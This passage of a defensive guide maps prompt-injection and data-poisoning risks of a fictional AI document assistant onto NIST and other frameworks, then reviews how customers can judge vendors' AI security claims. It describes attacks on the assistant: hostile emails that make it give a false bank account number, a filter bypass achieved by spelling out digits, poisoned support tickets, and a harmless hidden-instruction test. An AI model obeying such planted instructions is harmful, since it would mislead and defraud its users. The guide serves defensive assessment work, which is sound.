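ID.RA-09 applies to hardware and software. MITRE's SAFE-AI defines a model as a software program and its algorithms, so a model falls under ID.RA-09, but a batch of support tickets is data and belongs under Data Security (PR.DS). A vendor that downloads a model can check the file's hash, but this vendor never receives the file, so it should say so and point to its supplier entry. ID.RA-10 covers suppliers that the organisation hasn't yet taken on, so the questions the vendor asks its existing provider before each renewal belong under GV.SC-07,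 which covers the whole relationship.

Test results also belong in the Improvement category. ID.IM-02 covers improvements that an organisation identifies from security tests and exercises, including those it runs with suppliers. The finding of 14 successes in 200 attempts is evidence for Risk Assessment. Under ID.IM-02, the vendor should record what it changed as a result. It now handles bank details with ordinary code instead of the model, and it added the successful emails to the attacks it runs before each release. If a vendor has ten findings but no improvements recorded here, it isn't learning much from its tests. Megas and colleagues also suggest coordinated tests with the suppliers of models and data, so the vendor could send its provider the wording that worked.

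Under ID.IM-01, which covers improvements from evaluations, Megas and colleagues caution that accuracy often gives an incomplete picture of performance. In the ticket review, for example, if 40 of the 40,000 tickets were poisoned, a reviewer who approved every ticket without reading it would be 99.9% accurate. The share of poisoned tickets that reviewers catch is a much better measure.

### The two risks across all six functions

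The next table covers the outcomes that matter most for the two attacks. A blank cell means the outcome has little to do with that attack.

| Outcome | Prompt injection | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Govern.** GV.SC-07: understand, record and monitor supplier risks | The provider gives notice before it changes the model | The provider answers questions about its training data |
| **Identify.** ID.AM-03: maintain maps of network data flows | The diagram shows where outside text reaches the model | The diagram shows how tickets reach the training export |
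| ID.AM-07: maintain inventories of data and metadata | A list of the sources that outsiders can write to | A record of which tickets trained which model |
| ID.RA-09: check that software is authentic and intact | | A hash check, if the vendor downloads a model |
| **Protect.** PR.AA-05: limit and review permissions | Searches use only the user's access, and the assistant can't send email | Only named staff can change the training export |
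| PR.DS-01: protect stored data | | The approver signs the hash of each batch |
| PR.DS-10: protect data in use | The screen loads no outside images | |
| PR.DS-11: create, protect and test backups | | The vendor keeps earlier models and their tickets |
| PR.PS-01: manage configurations | The system prompt, filters and tools have version numbers | The vendor saves the settings of each fine-tuning run |
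| PR.PS-04: generate logs for monitoring | Logs cover inputs, answers and tool calls | Logs show which users received bad advice |
| **Detect.** DE.CM-09: monitor software and its data | Staff receive an alert after repeated failed tool calls | Staff receive an alert when an answer weakens a security setting |
| **Respond.** RS.MI-01: contain incidents | Staff switch off the affected tool or source | Staff withdraw the fine-tuned model |
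| RS.MI-02: eradicate incidents | Staff delete the email and its copy in the index | Staff replace the model, since deleting the ticket isn't enough |
| **Recover.** RC.RP-03: verify backups and other restoration assets before use | Staff check that a rebuilt index contains no planted text | Staff check that the older model never trained on the bad tickets |

The two columns differ most in how the vendor recovers. Megas and colleagues recommend that plans for AI incidents include reducing what the model can access, finding the problem in the logs and restoring a stable version of the model, possibly with an earlier dataset. Reducing access is the most effective of these steps against injection, because an attacker's email has no effect once the model can't read it or act on it. Restoring an older model achieves little, because the older model has the same trouble separating instructions from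 data. Under the outcome for resilience (PR.IR-03), Megas and colleagues acknowledge that if earlier models share a weakness to hostile input, it may be hard to build a model that resists such input.

Restoration is the main remedy for poisoning, but ordinary backup checks can miss that the backup is poisoned too. Suppose the vendor discovers in September that a fraudster filed false tickets the previous November. The vendor has a saved copy of the model it trained in January, and the file's hash matches. The match proves that nobody has altered the file since January, but the model had already learned from the false tickets by then. The vendor could discover this only from its training records, so a vendor with no evidence for ID.AM-07 can't meet RC.RP-03 either.

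Access limits and monitoring matter more for injection, but they can conflict. The assistant searches with the user's permissions, so an ordinary log shows that the user opened a file even if an attacker's email caused the search. Megas and colleagues recommend monitoring AI traffic separately, so that investigators can tell whether a person or an AI system started an event. They also want AI systems to have their own identities (PR.AA-01). The vendor can let the assistant keep the user's permissions and still meet this outcome if each log entry names both the user and the assistant.

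They give a related warning about data in use. A conventional database query returns only the records requested, while a search by meaning, like the assistant's, makes it harder to control what comes back. File permissions therefore have to limit the results, as a precise query otherwise would.

Supplier outcomes are more useful against poisoning than against prompt injection, though the distinction depends on what counts as a supply. Megas and colleagues treat all of a model's input, including what it reads in use, as part of its supply chain. By that definition, a stranger's email is a supply and prompt injection is partly a supply chain risk, so the vendor can sensibly list email among its data sources. But it can't vet everyone who writes to its customers, whereas it can put questions about training data into its contract with its model provider.

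Responsibility is less clear during an incident that starts in a rented model. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities between model developers, deployers and users as an area for future work, and NIST plans to update its incident response guidelines. In the meantime, the vendor should agree with its provider on whom to call and who may withdraw the model, and write this into its response plan.

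### What the Cyber AI Profile adds

NIST published the preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile on 16 December 2025. It has three focus areas: Secure covers the protection of AI systems, Defend covers the use of AI in cyber defence, and Thwart covers resistance to attackers who use AI. The document assistant's vendor mainly needs Secure. For each focus area, Megas and colleagues propose a priority for each subcategory: 1 for high, 2 for moderate and 3 for foundational. These are the priorities under Secure for the Risk Assessment outcomes, ID.IM-02 and the entries in the mapping table from Govern to Detect:

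| Priority under Secure | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| 1, high | GV.SC-07, ID.AM-03, ID.AM-07, ID.RA-01, ID.RA-03, ID.RA-04, PR.AA-05, PR.DS-01, PR.DS-10, PR.PS-01, PR.PS-04, DE.CM-09 |
| 2, moderate | ID.RA-02, ID.RA-07, ID.RA-09, PR.DS-11 |
| 3, foundational | ID.RA-05, ID.RA-06, ID.RA-08, ID.RA-10, ID.IM-02 |

The priority number is a guide to which subcategories need prompt attention because of AI in a company that already has a working security programme. Megas and colleagues stress that "foundational" doesn't mean low priority and that organisations should consider every subcategory. For most of the foundational entries above, they note only that standard cybersecurity practices apply. A vendor that worked only on the high priorities would find its vulnerabilities and estimate their likelihood, but would never rank the risks or choose a response.

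Priorities also differ by column. Handling vulnerability disclosures (ID.RA-08) has priority 3 under Secure but priority 1 under Thwart, because attackers with AI can exploit a known flaw faster. A vendor that reads only the Secure column could put off the process that Cline needed.

Megas and colleagues call the choice of priorities subjective and expect organisations to adjust them. The document assistant's vendor has good reason to raise the priority of backups (PR.DS-11) from moderate to high, because it relies on them to recover from poisoning. The vendor should record the change and the reason, as it would for a risk rating.

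Some of the draft's references are also out of date. Megas and colleagues rely on the 2025 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy and repeatedly cite "LLM03 Supply Chain" from OWASP's 2025 list. OWASP now uses LLM03 for excessive agency.

The comment period closed on 30 January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the themes of a January meeting about the draft, including the profile's stability over time, the need for consistent terms and requests for more specific guidance. NIST held three more working sessions in April and May. It was still reviewing comments in November 2026, according to *Cyber SI Profile*, the project's web page under its new name. The next step is an initial public draft. A vendor can use the current priorities to plan its work, but it should cite them as a preliminary draft, with the date, and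 be ready for them to change.

### From outcomes to controls

An outcome such as "limit permissions" doesn't include the steps for achieving it, so the vendor also needs controls, which are specific safeguards. NIST links outcomes to controls through informative references, which connect a subcategory to the relevant parts of other standards and guidelines. In August, NIST's *Using Informative References for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2026) announced the final version of a short guide to these references. The guide includes two sample use cases and directions to NIST's online tools.

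Many of the references are to Special Publication 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. Each example below pairs an outcome with one of the controls listed for it and applies that control to the document assistant.

| Outcome | Control in SP 800-53 | What the vendor does |
|---|---|---|
| PR.AA-05 | AC-6, least privilege | Removes the connector's permission to send email |
| DE.CM-09 | SI-4, system monitoring | Sets an alert for repeated failed tool calls |
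| GV.SC-07 | SR-6, supplier assessments and reviews | Questions the provider again before renewal |
| PR.DS-01 | SI-7, software, firmware and information integrity | Checks the signed hash before each upload |
| PR.DS-11 | CP-9, system backup | Saves each model with a record of its tickets |

The references are only a starting point, because someone still has to decide which controls matter for a language model and how to apply them. Megas and colleagues list twelve controls for PR.AA-05, including ones for wireless access and mobile devices, which do nothing about a malicious email to the assistant. They copied the lists unchanged from NIST's general crosswalk, so a payroll system would get the same twelve.

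NIST's control overlays are meant to help with that decision. An overlay is a set of controls selected from the catalogue and adapted to a particular setting. The project, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), covers adapting and using generative AI, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, and using AI agents, singly or in groups. The document assistant's vendor would need the overlay for generative AI because it fine-tunes a model, and probably the one for single agents because the assistant has tools. NIST was still developing the overlays when it published the draft profile, and gave an update on them at the January workshop.

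MITRE's SAFE-AI starts with the attacks in ATLAS and traces each one to controls in SP 800-53. It does this separately for four parts of a system: the environment (networks, computers and storage), the platform (the operating system and application software), the model and the data. A team must address each risk in at least one of these parts, and the same control often needs different checks in different parts. For integrity checks against poisoning, for example, an assessor might ask who can write to the folder that holds the ticket exports and, separately, whether the hash of the batch still matches.

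SAFE-AI also supplies interview questions for assessors, with model answers, and discusses the risk that remains after the controls are in place. This makes it more practical than the CSF for someone about to assess a product. But its definition of data covers only what developers use to train and tune models, which excludes the document assistant's search index. An assessor who follows the four parts literally could therefore overlook a planted document. The vendor can avoid this by assigning the index to either the environment or the platform and documenting the choice.

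The vendor can use SAFE-AI to list controls for the false account number, then use the CSF codes to show customers where those controls fit in their own programmes. If a control appears in only one of the lists, the vendor should find out why.

### The AI Risk Management Framework and its revision

SAFE-AI fits into NIST's Risk Management Framework, a seven-step process that US federal agencies generally follow to secure their systems. MITRE adds guidance to three of the steps: preparing, selecting controls and assessing them. The similarly named AI Risk Management Framework is a separate, voluntary document. It covers fairness, privacy, safety and reliability as well as security, under four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

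A vendor may need both the AI Risk Management Framework and CSF 2.0. If the document assistant gives a wrong account number because it misread an invoice, with no attacker involved, the error falls under the AI framework. If an attacker's email caused the error, the CSF applies too. The AI framework refers organisations to the CSF, among other tools, for cybersecurity risks.

The AI framework's successor, NIST's SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, is still a draft. NIST's diagram for it keeps the same four functions, so a vendor that has arranged its work under them may not have to start again. Until NIST finishes the new version, the vendor should cite version 1.0. The revision doesn't change any CSF codes, so the mapping of the two attacks can stay the same.

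### A mapping that changes nothing

Suppose that another vendor, with a product much like the document assistant, fills in all 106 subcategories for both risks. Its mapping has 212 entries and no gaps. Before the exercise it rated injection medium and poisoning low, and it gives the same ratings afterwards. These are five of its entries, with what an assessor would find by checking them:

| Code | Entry for both risks | What a check would find |
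|---|---|---|
| GV.SC-07 | "We assess all suppliers under our supplier policy." | The policy has no questions about training data |
| ID.AM-07 | "We maintain a data inventory." | The inventory leaves out the ticket exports |
| PR.AA-05 | "We enforce least privilege." | The email connector can still send messages |
| DE.CM-09 | "We monitor all systems 24 hours a day." | Staff watch the servers but not the model's inputs and answers |
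| RC.RP-03 | "We test our backups every quarter." | The backups contain customers' files but no earlier models |

The vendor has only turned NIST's outcomes into sentences that begin with "we". Each entry may be true of the company in general, which is why the mapping passed an internal review. A reader can often spot this without access to the product. The text is the same for injection and poisoning, although the two call for different evidence. No entry has a date, a test result or an owner, and none is blank or marked "not met". Old codes are another clue. A mapping to "CSF 2.0" that cites PR.AC-4, the entry for least privilege in version 1.1, is probably a copy of an earlier document.

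A first mapping should usually change at least one number, treatment or review date in the assessment. The document assistant's vendor, for example, found that it had no process for disclosures and had mistaken a residual risk estimate for an inherent one. In later years, a sound mapping may leave the ratings unchanged if the vendor mapped an honest assessment the year before and has changed little since.

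A good way to test an entry is to ask whether the rating would change if the entry were false. If the document assistant's staff stopped reading the riskiest tickets, the expected loss from poisoning would rise from $10,000 to $20,000 a year, so that entry supports the rating. If the vendor had no clean copy of an earlier model, replacing a poisoned one would take longer, and an incident could cost more than the estimated $4 million. If the rating would stay the same, either the entry has nothing to do with the risk or the vendor never used it to work out the rating.

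The same question works for outcomes that the vendor hasn't met. Witte treats technical risk registers as a way to bring risks from individual systems into company-wide decisions. A list of codes contributes little to that, because a board has nothing to decide when it reads "PR.AA-05: partly met". It would have a date to question and a person to ask if it read "The assistant can still send email until March, and the head of the search team has accepted the risk until then."

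## Judging a vendor's assessment from outside

A customer usually has to judge a vendor's assessment without seeing all of it. The vendor may publish a security page, answer a questionnaire and hold a certificate, and the customer has to work out from these whether anyone attacked the product and what happened.

### SAP's 2024 strategy

SAP is a German company that sells business software to more than 400,000 customers. In 2024 it published its *Generative AI Cybersecurity Strategy*, which applies the six CSF functions to generative AI. The last column of this table adds something a customer could ask for under each function.

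| Function | SAP's approach | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Assign responsibility for key development decisions and put AI through an ethics review | A feature that the review changed or delayed |
| Identify | Protect the data used for training and fine-tuning | A list of the datasets behind the product |
| Protect | Turn defensive goals into policies, controls and staff training | The live permissions of one AI feature |
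| Detect | Combine analysis of system events with explanations of the model's behaviour | An alert that a test attack set off |
| Respond | Prepare for injection flaws, which are harder to mitigate than flaws in ordinary software inputs | The plan for switching off a tool |
| Recover | Analyse the cause of an incident and track each improvement until it is part of company policy | One improvement, with its dates |

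SAP says three vulnerability risks of language models have the greatest potential for damage. The first is prompt injection, both through direct attacks and through instructions hidden in web pages that an agent reads. The second is unusual input that makes a model unpredictable, including "glitch tokens", which rarely appeared in the model's training data. The third is false output, including invented names of software packages. An attacker can register such a name, publish malicious code under it and wait for a programmer to trust the model's suggestion.

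SAP doesn't explain how it chose these three. "Potential for damage" is a judgment about impact, so the list doesn't show how likely each risk is. Data poisoning isn't on the list. SAP mentions it once, under data protection, where it calls controls such as classification and anonymisation essential against "accidental or intentional poisoning". Those two controls mainly keep data confidential. If the document assistant's vendor anonymised its support tickets, the false advice about two-step login would remain, and reviewers would lose the names that might show that one person had filed 40 of the tickets.

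SAP also mentions red teams once, in a passage on attackers who use AI. Its testers use the same offensive techniques to look for weaknesses in its products and services. These tests may include attacks on AI features, but SAP gives no schedule, method or results.

A strategy sets a direction, so it doesn't have to report results, but their absence becomes a problem if a customer files the strategy as proof of an assessment. SAP's *Business AI Roadmap* makes this mistake easier because it repeats the three risks and refers readers to the strategy for "precise actions taken", although the strategy consists mostly of general principles.

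### SAP's current position

SAP has since described its testing more directly. SAPinsider's *Ethics, Security, and Compliance Drive SAP’s Responsible AI Framework* reports on a May 2025 conference talk by Sudhakar Singh, SAP's head of responsible AI. Singh said SAP carries out threat modelling, risk assessments and red teaming on its AI products, including tests for prompt injection and unauthorised access to data. SAP also tests partners' models through preview access. The article gives no number of attempts, success rate or schedule.

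SAP's AI ethics policy, updated in June (SAP, 2026), requires staff to monitor and evaluate AI systems throughout their life cycle and to detect drift as early as possible. This is a broader commitment than a yearly review, but it sets no date that a customer can check. SAP also says on its responsible AI page that it tracks the OWASP Top 10, which covers both prompt injection and data poisoning, when it designs security for generative AI. The page doesn't include the edition of the list or SAP's own ratings.

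The same page has the heading "SAP is NIST certified", which is wrong. In an account of SAP's work with the CSF, NIST states that it "does not validate or endorse any individual organization". Another version of the page, SAP's *Responsible AI*, has "NIST aligned" instead. Under both headings, SAP describes Tier 3 alignment with version 1.1 of the CSF. The tiers run from 1 to 4 and describe how rigorously an organisation manages cyber risk.

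The claim is based on a method that SAP and the consultancy EY developed because the CSF relies on self-assessment, according to Barber, Hosseini and Westphal, who work for the two companies. One independent audit firm reviewed the method and a second validated the results. The second review matters because EY had checked a project it helped carry out. But SAP completed the work at the end of 2023, under the old version of the framework, and a tier for the whole company is weak evidence of how one AI feature responds to a malicious email.

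A customer could sort SAP's public claims like this:

| Claim | What supports it | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | An independent audit of how SAP manages AI, covering named products | Is the product we are buying on the certificate? |
| CSF Tier 3 | A self-assessment that outside auditors reviewed | Has SAP repeated it under version 2.0? |
| Tracking the OWASP Top 10 | SAP's own statement | Which edition, and how does each risk rate for this product? |
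| Red teaming of AI products | A conference talk | Which version, how many attempts and what results? |

The answers can go out of date quickly. In a January FAQ, SAP (2026) reserves the right to add, remove or replace the AI model in any of its products at any time, within the terms of its cloud agreement. Customers can choose the model for applications they build on SAP's platform, but not for built-in features. SAP says it wants to use the most suitable model as the market changes. A new model may well resist attacks better, but a customer who receives a test result still needs to know which model was tested.

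Some of the measures SAP lists against an attack also do less to stop it than the listing suggests. In a community post on the risks of generative AI, SAP includes a prompt registry among its answers to prompt injection. The registry records the author and version of each prompt, which prevents anyone from quietly editing a system prompt. It doesn't stop a fraudster from injecting instructions through an email to the document assistant, because that attack doesn't require editing the system prompt.

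Unlike the document assistant's vendor, SAP has a process for handling reported vulnerabilities. According to its guidelines (SAP, 2022), its security response team investigates reports, works with the people who submit them and tells customers about fixes through Security Notes. A customer should ask whether the team accepts a successful prompt injection as a vulnerability, since there may be no patch to send out.

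### What other vendors publish

Smaller vendors often publish less. OneShield, which makes software for insurers, lists its AI Hub in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry. *STAR Registry Listing for AI Hub* (2025) shows a self-assessment on version 1.0.2 of the Alliance's AI questionnaire and a listing date of 4 November 2025. An Australian company called Critical AI joined the registry in February 2026, and *Listings for Critical AI* (2026) describes the questionnaire as "Yes/No questions". A customer can learn from either listing that the vendor documented its controls and when it first did so, but a listing date and yes/no answers don't provide a ranking of risks or red-team results.

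Anthropic's system cards are much more informative about testing, but they describe models, not the products built on them. If a customer asks the document assistant's vendor about its product and the vendor forwards its model provider's card, the customer still knows nothing about the email connector or the support tickets.

Public statements help a customer most at the start, by showing which questions to ask. Customers who want the same information from every vendor normally use a standard questionnaire or require a certificate.

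### The FS-ISAC workbook

Banks and other financial companies share information about cyber threats through a group called FS-ISAC. Its *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024) accompanies a spreadsheet that a bank can use to decide what to ask a vendor and to record the answers.

The bank first rates its planned use from 1 to 3 in five areas: the use case, integration with the business, confidential data, business resiliency and the potential for exposure. The highest rating sets the level of the questionnaire. Suppose a bank rates its planned use of the document assistant 2, 2, 3, 1 and 2. The average is 2, but the vendor gets the full Level 3 questionnaire because of the 3 for confidential data. This rule is sensible because a serious risk in one area could be missed if the ratings were averaged.

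The questions cover seven areas, including model training, information security and the vendor's own suppliers. Level 1 is for research or education. Level 2 adds questions on vulnerability management and how the vendor validates its model, and Level 3 adds change management, logs and audits. A bank can move questions between levels. It should probably ask about change management at every level, since even a low-risk product can get a new model overnight.

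FS-ISAC says the answers "do not yield a risk rating". Each institution has to rate the vendor by its own method, because two banks can use the same product in very different ways. This is a strength if the bank has such a method, but without one, the finished spreadsheet can look like a completed assessment even though nobody has decided how risky the vendor is. The guide calls the final report a point-in-time record and leaves the interval between updates to the bank's policy.

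The workbook can show what a vendor claimed on a certain date, which is valuable in a dispute, but not whether the claims were true. The guide dates from February 2024. A bank could draw extra questions from a newer paper, FS-ISAC's *More Opportunity, Less Risk* (2025), which has steps on keeping an inventory of data sources, building test plans and tracking new model vulnerabilities.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's questionnaire

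The questionnaire behind the OneShield and Critical AI listings is longer and more uniform. It follows the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, which has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). The questionnaire's latest edition, the Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), came out in June.

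One of the questionnaire's sample questions is "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" A vendor can truthfully answer yes even if it has never attacked its own product. Customers should first read the section where vendors justify their answers and provide evidence. For a question about testing, "Yes, see our security policy" is a much weaker answer than "Yes, an outside firm tested version 4.2 in February, and we can show you its report under a confidentiality agreement".

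A vendor can go further and seek a badge or a certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* sets out the choices:

| Status | Who checks the answers | What a customer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, self-assessment | Nobody outside the vendor | The vendor has made specific claims in public |
| Level 1, Valid-AI-ted badge | An automated grader | The written answers met the grader's standard |
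| Level 2 | An independent assessor | Somebody outside the vendor examined the controls within the stated scope |

The badge needs the most care. SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance brings AI-assisted auditing to cloud computing* describes the Alliance's automated grading of cloud providers' self-assessments. An AI system scores each answer and sends the report privately to the company that submitted it. Members of the Alliance can resubmit as often as they like, and other companies up to ten times. The grading should produce clearer answers, since vague ones can lose marks. But the system grades the text, which a vendor can improve without changing the product.

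### HITRUST's certification

HITRUST, a US certification body, offers an AI security certification that requires more than written answers. Its specification lists 13 threats, with separate entries for prompt injection, data poisoning, model poisoning, compromised third-party models and compromised third-party datasets. Depending on its product, a vendor has to meet up to 44 AI requirements on top of an ordinary HITRUST security assessment. The AI requirements include red teaming, cleaning datasets, and checking the origin and integrity of AI components.

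HITRUST's certification is for companies that build AI into a system they provide. A vendor can qualify even if it rents a model and never fine-tunes it. For some requirements, such as the security of training data, it may be able to rely on its provider's certified controls. A company whose staff paste text into another company's chatbot can't qualify, because it has an AI process but no AI system of its own. HITRUST also doesn't certify software that nobody has installed yet.

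The certificate lasts for one or two years, depending on which HITRUST assessment it accompanies. If the document assistant's vendor changes its model, tools or data every two months, it could make a dozen changes before a two-year certificate expires. A customer should ask when the assessment was done, which systems it covered, and what the vendor has changed since.

A certification can establish that the required controls existed in the systems it covers. This is better evidence than a self-assessment, and it is especially useful to a customer who has no specialists to read test reports. But it doesn't provide an attack success rate, and a vendor can meet a red-teaming requirement with an easy test.

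### Whether good answers predict good security

There is little independent evidence on whether vendors with better questionnaire answers suffer fewer attacks on their AI products. A convincing study would have to record many vendors' answers, follow the vendors for several years and count the incidents. Counting them would be difficult because prompt injection and data poisoning can both go unnoticed.

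HITRUST cites as evidence its own latest Trust Report on certified organisations that did not report a breach over a two-year period. HITRUST sells the certification, so it has an interest in the result. Companies that can afford and pass a demanding assessment may also have been safer to begin with. And few reported breaches across ordinary IT systems is weak evidence about threats such as poisoned training data, which may never lead to a reported breach.

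A large customer can check how far to trust its vendors' answers by asking a random sample of them for evidence. If 50 of a bank's vendors say they test for prompt injection, the bank can pick ten at random and ask each for the date and results of its last test. If only four can provide them, the other 40 answers deserve much less confidence. This check measures how often vendors can support a yes, though it doesn't show that the four who did are secure.

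### Six requests

A customer with an hour to assess a vendor will learn more from six specific requests than from another general questionnaire. The answers below are about the document assistant, and all their details are invented.

| Request | A good answer | A poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which version did you test, and what has changed since? | "Version 4.2, with the model from January and both filters on. We have since taken bank details away from the model, and we tested again." | "We test our platform continuously." |
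| How many attacks did you try, and by what route? | "200 attempts by incoming email, using 20 different emails. 14 succeeded." | "Thousands of automated tests, with a 99% pass rate." |
| Can you describe a test that the product failed? | "Our first fix was a filter. Testers got round it in 22 of 200 attempts by spelling out the account number." | "We had no critical findings." |
| Which risk rating changed this year, and why? | "The false account number fell from $42,000 a year to under $4,500, after 400 attacks on the new design failed." | "All our ratings remain low or medium." |
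| Which risks are still open, and who accepted them? | "The weekly summary can still show a false number. The head of search must fix it by May, and the finance director accepted the risk until then." | "We have mitigated all identified risks." |
| What evidence do you have from your model provider? | "It described its data filters but no search for backdoors, so we rate the likelihood as unknown." | "Our provider is a recognised industry leader." |

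A vendor could truthfully give any of the poor answers in the table. A 99% pass rate might come from thousands of attempts to make the assistant swear. A vendor could report "no critical findings" after a careful test of a sound product or after an inexperienced tester spent an afternoon on it.

The request for a failed test is the most revealing, because a team that has really attacked a generative AI product will almost always have a failure to describe. The customer should ask separately about prompt injection and data poisoning, since a vendor that has tested only for prompt injection will have no data poisoning failure to describe. A vendor that has tested for both might explain that its reviewers caught 17 of 20 false tickets planted in a batch, what the other three had in common, and which check it added.

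Unchanged ratings aren't always a bad sign, but the vendor should be able to show this year's tests and explain why they support the old ratings.

These requests shouldn't create much new work for a vendor that follows the Cloud Security Alliance's controls. In its guidelines for auditors, the Alliance expects independent penetration tests to cover prompt injection. Auditors also look for a plan to address each audit finding, with an owner, dates and proof of completion, and check whether broader certificates included risks specific to AI. A vendor that needs weeks to find out which version its testers attacked probably didn't record it.

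A dishonest vendor could invent good answers, so the customer should check a few of them. The release notes should match the version number the vendor gave. An engineer who worked on the fix can usually explain it without a script, while a salesperson can only repeat the summary. The customer can also ask to run a small test on a trial account. For example, an employee sends the account an email with a harmless hidden instruction to end every answer with the word "heron", then asks the assistant about that email. If the word appears, an outsider's text can control the model's output. If it doesn't appear in ten attempts, the customer has learned little about the true success rate, but can still compare the results with the vendor's description of its filters.

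Customers' reactions to an assessment also influence what vendors report. If a bank rejects a vendor that reported 14 successful attacks and buys from one that reported none because it never looked, other vendors will learn not to test, or at least not to admit that they did. A reviewer should give credit for a failure that the vendor found and fixed, and ask more questions about a perfect score.

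### What vendors withhold, and how to compromise

Vendors have some good reasons to withhold details. The text of an attack email that worked in testing could help an attacker, especially before the vendor has fixed the weakness, and it might work on similar products from other companies. Test records can contain another customer's data, and the vendor's contract with the model provider may forbid sharing what the provider disclosed. HITRUST's requirements include limiting the release of technical information about an AI system, so a vendor that publishes everything could fail an assessment.

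Vendors also have less admirable reasons for disclosing little. A competitor can quote a published success rate in a sales presentation, and a customer who later sues may use a written list of open risks as evidence against the vendor.

None of the security reasons justifies withholding everything. A total such as "14 of 200 attempts succeeded" tells an attacker almost nothing useful. A breakdown by route is more sensitive because it could show that attacks through saved attachments succeed much more often than attacks through emails, so the vendor might reasonably withhold it until the fix is in place. After that, the vendor has much less reason to keep it secret.

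Several compromises can give the customer enough to make a decision:

- **A private portal.** SAP keeps resources beyond its public Trust Center in My Trust Center, which is open only to customers and partners. A vendor could put dated test summaries in such a place. The login protects the information but doesn't make it any more specific.
- **A conversation with a specialist.** ASUG's *SAP Cloud Security Deep Dive*, from an association of SAP's users, describes SAP staff who answer security questionnaires and put customers in touch with experts when they need more depth. The customer should write down the answers and ask the vendor to confirm them.
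- **A supervised reading.** The vendor shows the full report on a shared screen, under a confidentiality agreement, and keeps the only copy. The reviewer can check the attempts, dates and failures without taking away a working attack.
- **A letter from an independent tester.** The letter gives the version, routes, number of attempts, successes and remaining weaknesses, but leaves out the wording of the attacks. The tester should sign it, since a vendor that writes its own summary can leave out the worst finding.
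- **A term in the contract.** The Alliance's guidelines list change management, incident communication and a right to audit among the provisions that service agreements should contain. A customer could add a duty to give notice before a change of model and to share the results of the tests that follow.

A small customer may get none of these from a large vendor. The customer can then record the likelihood as unknown, as the document assistant's vendor does for its model provider, and limit the damage an attack could do. A company that can't find out how the assistant was tested might connect it to one shared mailbox instead of everyone's email, give it no access to contracts or payroll, and have staff confirm every change of bank details by phone.
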